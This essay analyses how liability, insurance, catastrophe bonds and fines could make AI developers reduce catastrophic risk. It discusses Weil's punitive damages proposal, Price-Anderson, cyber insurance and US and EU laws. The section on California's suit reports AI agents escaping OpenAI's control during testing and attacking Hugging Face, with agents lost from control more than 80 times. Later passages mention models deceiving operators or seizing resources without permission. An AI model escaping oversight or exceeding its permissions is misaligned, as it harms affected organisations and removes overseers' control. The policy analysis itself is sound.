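### Poor estimates and suppressed accidents

Another objection is that juries would estimate the risk badly. If the victims' expert put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1% and the company's expert put it at 0.01%, the punitive damages would be $10 billion or $100 million, depending on whom the jury believed. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed, while a regulator has to decide earlier.

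The jury's advantage is smaller than it seems. Weil also wants the estimate to reflect only what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. Experts can use the accident to choose which scenarios to study, but not as a reason to raise the probability. A regulator can also often manage with a rougher estimate than a jury, which has to choose a number. For example, a measure that costs $20 million and halves the risk is worth requiring because it would prevent at least $50 million of expected harm, whichever expert is right.

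Developers might also focus on preventing the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of catastrophe. The formula partly protects against this. If the company in the clinical trial injured 50 people instead of 100 and N stayed the same, each victim would receive $40 million instead of $20 million, and the company would still pay $2 billion. It could lower its punitive damages only by reducing N. But Weil acknowledges that a company that prevents every small accident pays no punitive damages, even if the larger risk is as high as before. A company that hides its small accidents well enough also pays nothing.

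Liability also gives developers little incentive to fund safety research that all of them could use. Suppose a new safety technique would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $30 million in damages. Together they would save $150 million, but no single developer would spend $100 million to save $30 million while its rivals copied the result. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) recommends prizes and other public subsidies for such research.

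Lawsuits cannot realistically address some harms. Election interference is unlikely to lead to a claim for damages. If a developer publishes details of its model that help rivals catch up, and the leading company then rushes to release something dangerous, no court would hold the developer that published the details responsible. A foreign developer may have no assets in the country where the harm occurs. Governments are often immune from suits, and Weil doubts that damages would influence officials much, since they respond more to politics than to money.

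### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung took a more modest view of liability in a 2024 article for the American legal publication Lawfare. By Weil's account, they see tort law, the law of civil wrongs, mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper AI regulation. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms or change as fast as the technology, and worry that some developers will go ahead regardless of what they might have to pay.

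Weil replies that regulators understand frontier models less well than developers do, so some regulations will be too strict and others too loose. Rules work well for spreading known precautions, which developers facing liability would probably adopt anyway, but they do little to get companies to look for new ones.

The two sides agree more than their labels suggest. Weil would accept direct regulation of openly released models and of security against foreign governments. Weil also calls compulsory insurance a hybrid of liability and regulation, since it is a condition for releasing a model. Weil has the stronger case on inventing new precautions. The gap-filler view is more convincing for catastrophes that could come without warning, because neither a bankrupt company nor its insurer can pay for them afterwards, while a safety rule can apply before release. Shavell's comparison of liability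 with regulation also favors regulation for harms too large for the injurer to pay.

The United States has few binding federal rules on AI safety, so the gap that liability would have to fill is large.

### The American turn to liability

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration made liability central to its AI policy, but did not adopt most of the changes Weil wants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules.

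Existing law may not cover the cases that worry people most. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts without instructions. Weil warns in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. There are also few precedents on how careful a developer has to be.

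The administration has sent mixed signals about enforcement. On 9 October its new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. In November it advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report serious incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That advice concerns action by federal agencies, so it would not prevent victims or states from suing.

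### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which involved hundreds of AI agents and lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during experiments, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

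Those allegations resemble a negligence case, but Bonta's claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Public nuisance concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares.

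OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation per misled customer, as California courts have sometimes done, the penalties for a million customers would total $5 billion.

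The suit does not ask for damages to compensate Hugging Face, so it will not settle what a developer owes the victim of an autonomous agent. Its most important effect may be a court order about how OpenAI tests its models. Such an order would be closer to direct regulation than to making developers pay for harm, although it would apply only to OpenAI.

### Proposals in Congress

Several proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. Victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue over defective design or inadequate warnings, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. The harms covered by the bill include physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and mental anguish.

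The bill would also make defects easier to prove. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a design defect without proof of any specific fault if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. That could matter for AI, since even developers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did. But courts have little experience of what "ordinarily" causes a new type of AI accident.

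A narrower bill on hacking, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills, so courts would still have to decide whether it had taken enough care, the same question that makes negligence hard to prove.

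Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. This matters because third parties have no contract with the developer and could not have chosen a safer product.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, reserves strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims of a catastrophe wouldn't have to prove a defect. For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer would also be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or modified versions of it. However, strict liability is least effective for catastrophes because developers are least able to pay for them. Without compulsory insurance or Weil's punitive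 damages, the bill would leave the company with $100 billion in assets facing the same $100 million incentive.

Other proposals would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in June 2025 that would shield them from some civil suits if they published their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). Disclosure could help customers and researchers find dangers, but a protected developer would have less financial reason to fix them.

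Anthropic (2026) opposed this kind of trade in *Advanced AI Framework*, its policy proposal from June, even though it would be a likely defendant itself. The proposal recommends that compliance with a federal safety regime should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law, and that federal law should not interfere with victims' ordinary claims in state courts. This makes economic sense, since a developer that is immune once it follows the rules gains nothing from taking precautions the rules do not require.

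### The European Union

The European Union has gone further than the United States in adapting product liability to AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A victim must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

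The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose evidence, and the court can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

These rules compensate individuals for death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not businesses, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use them. They also don't cover purely financial losses, such as money stolen by a caller with a cloned voice. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could help a developer whose model behaves in a way no test revealed, and it removes part of the incentive for new safety research that Weil expects strict liability to create.

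In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the remaining cases through claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's failure to follow its legal duties had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore still depend mainly on each country's own law.

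### Who pays when developers and users are both at fault

An AI agent's behaviour depends partly on how the developer trained it and partly on the instructions from the business using it. American law hasn't settled how the developer and the business should share liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that banks, shops and airlines are already using agents in more of their work, so the question now affects companies outside the AI industry too.

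Splitting damages between a developer and its customer can weaken both sides' incentives to prevent harm. Suppose an airline's AI agent could cause $10 million of harm, and the developer could cut the chance of that by one percentage point for $60,000, preventing $100,000 of expected harm. If a court would divide the damages equally, the developer would save only $50,000, so it would leave the agent as it is. The airline would also save $50,000, so the two companies could agree to share the cost. A developer could realistically make such an agreement with a large airline, but not with millions of smaller customers, who may not know that the change is possible.

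The proposals disagree about how to divide liability between developers and users. Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that uses an AI system could be liable for misusing it or modifying it without permission. The business could ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill exempts businesses and other users entirely. Its companion bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would divide the cost according to each company's contribution to the harm and prevent a developer from arguing that its model "acted on its own". The Fulcrum describes a federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools.

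Exempting developers from all liability for misuse would be a serious weakness. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital probably can't pay for the harm, so the developer may be the only party that the threat of damages could influence. The developer could check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests or refuse to help with hacking. But making the developer pay for everything would give careless businesses little reason to supervise their agents. A better rule would hold each party responsible for the precautions it was best placed to take, and let victims collect the full amount from either party if the other cannot pay.

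Courts would still have to decide which precautions those were. The Hugging Face case offers little guidance because OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test, so no separate user could share the blame.

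## Insurance, shared funds and catastrophe bonds

A court can order a developer or its customer to pay in full for an accident, but the victims get little if neither has the money. Insurance adds a company that can pay. The insurer has a reason to prevent accidents, but the developer has less reason to be careful because someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard.

### Two effects of one policy

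Suppose a new law makes the developer in the $10 million example liable for the whole $2 billion accident, and the developer could afford to pay. It would install the safety measure, which now cuts its expected losses by $20 million. But if it buys insurance for the full amount, at a premium based on its revenue, it no longer has a financial reason to install the measure.

An insurer that can check whether a developer has installed the measure can restore the incentive by charging $20 million less to those that have. The insurer can also leave the developer with part of the loss. If the developer must pay the first $200 million of any claim, the measure saves the developer $2 million in expected losses, so any premium discount above $8 million is enough.

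Insurers can also inspect their customers, make precautions a condition of cover, and refuse to pay customers who break the terms. Some pay for research, because an insurer that covers several developers can profit from a safety technique that none of them would fund alone. American car insurers did something similar when they jointly funded an institute that develops safety technology and crash ratings, an example from Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

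### When insurers make an industry safer

Trout's article sets out when these efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in the AI insurance market, but did the research before joining and without its funding.

In this framework, the effect of insurance depends on how careful companies would be without it. If they would already take the right amount of care, insurance cannot improve on that and may make them less careful. Insurers can help when companies take too little care for other reasons. A company may have too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, expect a government bailout, or fear that rivals will copy its safety research. Its managers may also be too confident to think about rare disasters.

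How much insurers achieve depends on the risk and the insurer. They put more effort into a few large policies than into many small ones, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialised insurers do better than general ones. Insurers struggle when the technology or the law keeps changing, or when harm appears decades later, as it did with asbestos. They also need clear rules on who is liable, because otherwise fighting claims may be cheaper than preventing accidents.

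Trout concludes that insurance could do the most to reduce harm from rare accidents that cost more than $100 million and hurt outsiders. It could do less when the victims are customers, who can often buy from someone else.

Several studies show that insurers can change behaviour. In one that Trout cites, American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer. The economist Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that small oil and gas producers in Texas did less environmental damage after the state required them to carry financial cover for such damage.

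Michigan used to run a shared fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, without charging riskier sites more. After the fund closed, tank owners had to buy private insurance with premiums that reflected their risk. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Trout counts such leaks as catastrophic pollution, but a typical one costs far less than $100 million to clean up. The result is therefore better evidence for risk-based premiums than for the claim that insurers do the most good with catastrophes.

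### The nuclear industry's shared bill

Nuclear power has the longest record of compulsory insurance against catastrophe. In the 1950s insurers would not cover reactors for anything close to the damage an accident could cause, and companies would not build them without protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the most private insurance available, which was $60 million at the time. The government added $500 million of cover, and the act capped liability at the total. An official study that year estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage.

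Congress later replaced the government's cover with a layer that the industry pays for. Each large reactor site must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the industry splits the excess equally across the country's reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge of up to 5% applies if claims and legal costs exceed the total available. With about 95 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. Operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor each year for one accident, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress would decide what else to do for the victims.

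If an American nuclear accident did $10 billion of harm, private insurers would pay the first $500 million and operators would owe $100 million for each of the country's 95 reactors. The operator that caused the accident would owe no more per reactor than the others. Japan expects compensation for the Fukushima accident to reach about $60 billion. An American accident on that scale would exhaust both the insurance and the operators' payments, leaving taxpayers or the victims to bear more than $40 billion.

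The two layers create different incentives. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the private cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums to what the inspectors find. The second layer charges safe and dangerous reactors the same amount, so it gives operators little reason to improve their own plants, but it does give them a reason to worry about one another's. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own institute to inspect and rate plants. A mutual insurer, owned by its customers, covers the operators' damaged property and lost output.

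Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives insurers much of the credit for the nuclear industry's later safety record. Serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%, while each plant produces more energy. But federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and operators risk losing a plant worth billions of dollars regardless of their insurance. There is no similar American industry without compulsory insurance to compare it with, so nobody can say how much of the improvement insurers caused.

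There is a stronger case that the act subsidises the industry, because operators pay nothing for the risk of harm above the cap, though the size of the subsidy is less clear. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress had adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates vary so much partly because they depend on the chance of an accident larger than any the country has had. Three Mile Island cost the private insurers about $71 million, and no accident has required money from the second layer.

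### Charging dangerous research for its risk

Biologists who experiment on dangerous viruses can also cause more harm than their institutions could pay for. In 2012 researchers published experiments that made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while opponents feared it would cause one. The American government commissioned a study, which quantified the risk of an accident but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

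In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie propose a way to decide whether to fund risky research without measuring its benefits. An expert assessor or an insurer would price the risk, and the researchers would add that price to their grant application. Reviewers, who already consider the cost of equipment and salaries, would then judge whether the project was worth its full cost.

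Suppose an experiment needs a $1 million grant and has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million, so the application would ask for $11 million. Reviewers might still approve it if the science were important enough. The researchers could also look for a safer method. If a weakened virus cut the risk by 99%, the total would fall to $1.1 million.

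One way to price the risk of laboratory accidents is to make laboratories liable for them, even without negligence, and require them to insure. Insurers would then have a reason to estimate the risk accurately, and laboratories to reduce it. A leak of foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright in England in 2007 shows why the law might have to change. Investigators traced the outbreak to badly maintained drains, but nobody could show that a particular party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and consumers bore the cost. No insurer could pay for a global pandemic, so the law would also need to cap liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents.

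Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and charge the laboratory in advance. This also works when a terrorist uses published research, since nobody has to prove afterwards which paper helped. The government's study found that the risk of deliberate misuse was at least as large as the risk of accidents, which favours the public charge. But researchers and their funders might press the public body to set a low charge, and unlike an insurer, it would lose no money by agreeing.

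Either version could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents if a report raised their costs. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers from raising premiums after an accident, which would protect reporting but also stop insurers from using some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous. Some research might also move to countries without a charge, though leading journals could require proof of insurance before publishing it.

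The United States has since relied on restricting funding rather than pricing risk. An executive order in May 2025 paused federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials wrote new rules.

### The disappointing record of cyber insurance

Insurers have sold cover against hacking for more than two decades. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that this cover did little to make customers more secure. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers knew little about how often they happened or what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods. In 2019 and 2020, a surge of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

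Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires that often missed details such as how a company had set up its encryption, and they feared that closer inspection would drive customers to competitors. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often got no discount, like the developer whose insurer ignored its $10 million safety measure.

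Insurers did not always learn from the attacks they covered. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept findings out of the record in case someone sued. This could reduce what the insurer had to pay, but it also hid information that might have prevented later attacks.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be harder still. A company may never learn that an attacker used AI to write the software that damaged it, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. A fault in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff are more hopeful about risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may be common enough for insurers to count. For the other risks, they want governments to start by requiring companies to report risks and incidents.

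Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring some precautions, such as a second login step. AI insurers can also test a model cheaply by trying to make it misbehave, which nobody could do with a working nuclear reactor. Trout adds that even a crude premium discourages excessive activity, because it rises as a company does more business.

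The argument about crude premiums does not address the main criticism, because a premium based on size works much like a tax on revenue and gives a developer no reason to install a safety measure. Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable, but insurers can profit by charging enough in total, even if their customers are no safer. Continuous scanning is a better answer, though finding a badly protected server is easier than finding out whether a model would deceive its operators.

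Most cyber policies exclude catastrophes or cover only small amounts, so they are a poor guide to how insurers would handle an AI disaster. Trout uses nuclear power as the example instead. In the 1970s insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for a year), while a government report put the figure at one in 20,000. Trout says the insurers were right to within an order of magnitude. Large American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core meltdown, so the insurers' figure fits only if "serious" includes lesser accidents.

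The two sides agree on some points despite reaching different conclusions. Trout also wants companies to share incident data, and accepts that insurers may spend money on lawyers instead of safety unless the law makes liability clear.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most business insurance policies in 2026 cover losses from AI without mentioning it, because insurers wrote them before companies adopted generative AI widely. That may soon change. More than 60 insurers applied during the year to exclude AI from future policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington research organisation CSIS. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. An approval lets an insurer exclude AI but doesn't require it to, so the figure doesn't show how many customers will lose cover.

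CSIS worries that businesses will avoid AI if they can't insure it. The effect on safety is less obvious. A business that loses cover has to bear its own AI losses, which gives it more reason to be careful if it has the money to pay. But an exclusion applies to careful and careless businesses alike, and insurers won't inspect risks they don't cover.

Some insurers see an opportunity in AI, and specialist firms such as Armilla AI, Testudo and AIUC are developing cover for it. Munich Re, a large German insurer, evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and now insures its performance. Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before agreeing to cover them. These policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

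Frontier developers face much larger claims. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover, which would pay 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case.

Anthropic warned more broadly in its IPO prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

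Companies have a legal reason to list every risk in a prospectus, since shareholders may sue over one they left out. Even so, Anthropic's risk section was unusually long. It ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The insurance warning is also consistent with how little cover the market offers.

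### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout doubts that the market alone will fill this gap, and recommends requiring developers to buy catastrophe-only insurance from one specialised insurer. Developers could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because it would have little independence. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, which developers would own jointly, paying premiums based on their risk and level of activity.

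*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for research. All three authors have a professional interest in the growth of AI insurance, and Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC.

A mutual with five members would spread the cost of a catastrophe poorly. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. Fair premiums would be $100 million each, or $500 million in total, so one accident would use up 20 years of premiums. Trout accepts that pooling works badly for such risks and expects the benefit to come from monitoring. If members had to share the bill equally, each would owe $2 billion for an accident at any of them, so each would have a strong reason to monitor the others.

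But the members would also be competitors. When nuclear operators began inspecting one another's plants, most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers. AI developers have much more to lose by showing rivals an unreleased model. They might also agree on lenient standards that keep premiums low. Trout points out that no single member would control the board. That would restrain one careless developer, but a majority could still vote for lax standards.

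Competition law may be less of an obstacle, because American insurers are already exempt from much of it. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, so the mutual could not shut out a developer arbitrarily. If developers refused to form a mutual, Trout would have the government require them to carry insurance and push insurers to provide it jointly, in a pool like American Nuclear Insurers.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

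Insurers would need some idea of what an AI catastrophe might cost in order to cover one. Terrorism posed the same problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Many insurers limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it, which held up large construction projects because banks often required it. The US government agreed to share future losses, and it now requires insurers to estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost them. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

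Officials might ask each insurer to add up the claims it would have to pay under its existing policies if an AI-driven cyberattack cut off electricity to several states for a week. The totals could show that many insurers are exposed to the same event without having charged for it.

A premium also depends on how likely the event is, which such an exercise doesn't establish. If the attack would cost insurers $50 billion, the fair premium is $50 million a year at annual odds of one in 1,000 and $500 million at one in 100. But Trout argues that drawing attention to a danger is valuable even when the odds are uncertain. In Trout's case studies, insurers did fairly well at pricing catastrophes they knew about, and made their worst mistakes with events they had not considered, such as long business closures during a pandemic.

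CSIS also recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop for AI losses too large for private insurers, layered like Price-Anderson. The terrorism programme, also a government backstop, charges insurers nothing in advance and recovers money only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that this made insurers less careful than those in comparable foreign schemes. An AI backstop would be less likely to have that effect if developers paid for it in advance, at rates that reflected their risk.

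### How a catastrophe bond would pay

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers won't. Since the 1990s insurers have used catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI.

A developer that wanted $100 million of cover would set up a separate company to issue the bond. Investors would pay $100 million to that company, which would keep it in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, much like an insurance premium. If no disaster happened before the bond ended, usually after three to five years, the investors would get their $100 million back. If a disaster met the conditions in the contract, the separate company would release some or all of the money for compensation, and the investors would lose that amount. The bond could pay even if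 the disaster bankrupted the developer, because the separate company would already hold the money.

AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and would want another four to six times that for taking the risk. The coupon would therefore be 10% to 14%, or $10 million to $14 million a year for $100 million of cover. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million.

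The likely buyers of AI catastrophe bonds are hedge funds, funds that specialise in insurance risk, and other large investors. Hurricane bonds appeal to them partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. An AI disaster probably would affect it, so an investor who also owned technology shares could lose money on both the bonds and the shares. Some buyers might protect themselves by betting against those shares.

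The contract also has to define a disaster. AI Frontiers considers three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Example for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Court decision | A court orders the developer to pay damages above a set amount | Victims may wait years |
| Measurable event | A model gains control of more than a set amount of resources without permission | The event may not match the harm |
| Industry-wide losses | AI-related losses across all developers pass a set total | A careful developer shares the cost of others' failures |

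Tying payment to a measurable event allows quick payment, but the event can be a poor match for the harm, as it was with the World Bank's pandemic bonds. The bonds paid nothing for an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few of the deaths occurred in a second country. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but the outbreak did not meet all the conditions until the end of March 2020. AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers, so that money would be set aside after a technical failure and released after a court ruling.

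Another design, the AI risk bond, would let each developer write its own trigger and rely on investors to demand a higher return for a bad one. This seems unlikely to work, because investors keep their money when a bond doesn't pay out and so would accept a lower return for a trigger that was almost never met. Someone else, such as a regulator, would have to make sure the bond was useful to victims.

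To make developers safer, AI Frontiers proposes tying each bond's coupon to an independent index of the developer's safety practices. The incentive could be large, because investors want to be paid several times their expected loss. If they demand six times that loss, cutting the annual chance of a full payout from 2% to 1% lowers the coupon on a $500 million bond from $60 million to $30 million. An insurance premium equal to the expected loss would fall by only $5 million for the same cover.

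The discount would make models safer only if the index measured risk well. Otherwise, developers could learn to score well without reducing the danger, as they could with a tax discount for passing safety tests. AI Frontiers argues that a lack of buyers for the bonds at a plausible price would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean investors did not trust the index.

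## Fines for breaking rules and rewards for reporting breaches

An index of safety practices relies on what developers disclose, so a developer that hides a failed test may score better than one that reports it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose certain risks and accidents, and fine those that don't. These fines change a developer's conduct only if they are large enough and the developer expects to be caught.

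### How large a fine has to be

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, analysed lawbreaking as a choice that depends on costs and gains. On this view, a company that cares only about its average profit obeys a rule when

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch and punish a breach, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

In the $10 million example, the developer gains $8 million by leaving out the safety measure. If the authorities catch half of all such breaches, a fine above $16 million makes them unprofitable on average. The fine has to exceed $160 million if they catch one in 20, and $800 million if they catch one in 100. In the last case, the fine has to outweigh the gains from all 100 breaches, because the developer keeps the $792 million it made from the 99 that went undetected.

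Very large fines cannot fully make up for rare inspections, although raising a fine costs almost nothing and inspectors and lawyers cost money. A company worth $300 million cannot pay an $800 million fine. Judges may also hesitate to ruin a company over a modest breach, so raising the fine can lower the chance that anyone pays it. And if the fine for filing a report late is as large as the fine for hiding a disaster, a company that is already late has little reason to file.

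Becker did not aim to stop every breach. The *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics* explains that enforcement costs money, so beyond some point preventing more crime costs society more than it saves. Under this principle, a fine reflects the harm to other people rather than the offender's gain. Leaving out the measure costs others $18 million, so with a one-in-20 chance of detection the fine would be $360 million. A developer with unusually high costs would leave the measure out under this fine, as it would under a charge on risk. A fine for lying to a regulator should instead be large enough that lying is never profitable.

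### Ten minutes of sales

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents within 15 days. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties over missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements, or breaches of a company's own framework.

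New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its requirements for safety frameworks and yearly independent audits begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

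| Law | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 (frameworks and audits 2028) |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026 |

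A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes and $3 million in about half an hour. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of sales.

A $1 million penalty cannot deter the $8 million breach even if the state catches it every time. The European maximum could deter it if the state caught little more than half a percent of such breaches. More profitable breaches require a higher detection rate. If skipping a required test let the developer release a model sooner and earn an extra $100 million, even a $1.5 billion fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 6.7%.

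The European figure is uncertain. The European Commission's *Article 101* bases the fine on turnover in the preceding financial year. If the developer's sales had quadrupled since then, 3% would come to $375 million, less than three days of current sales. The Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and keep the fine proportionate to the breach. The EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine.

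American legislators considered much heavier penalties. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York made similar cuts, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, limited penalties to 10% of the cost of computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. On a $1 billion training run, that would have meant $100 million and then $300 million. Unlike a fixed maximum, which deters a developer less as its sales grow, a percentage keeps pace with the developer's size.

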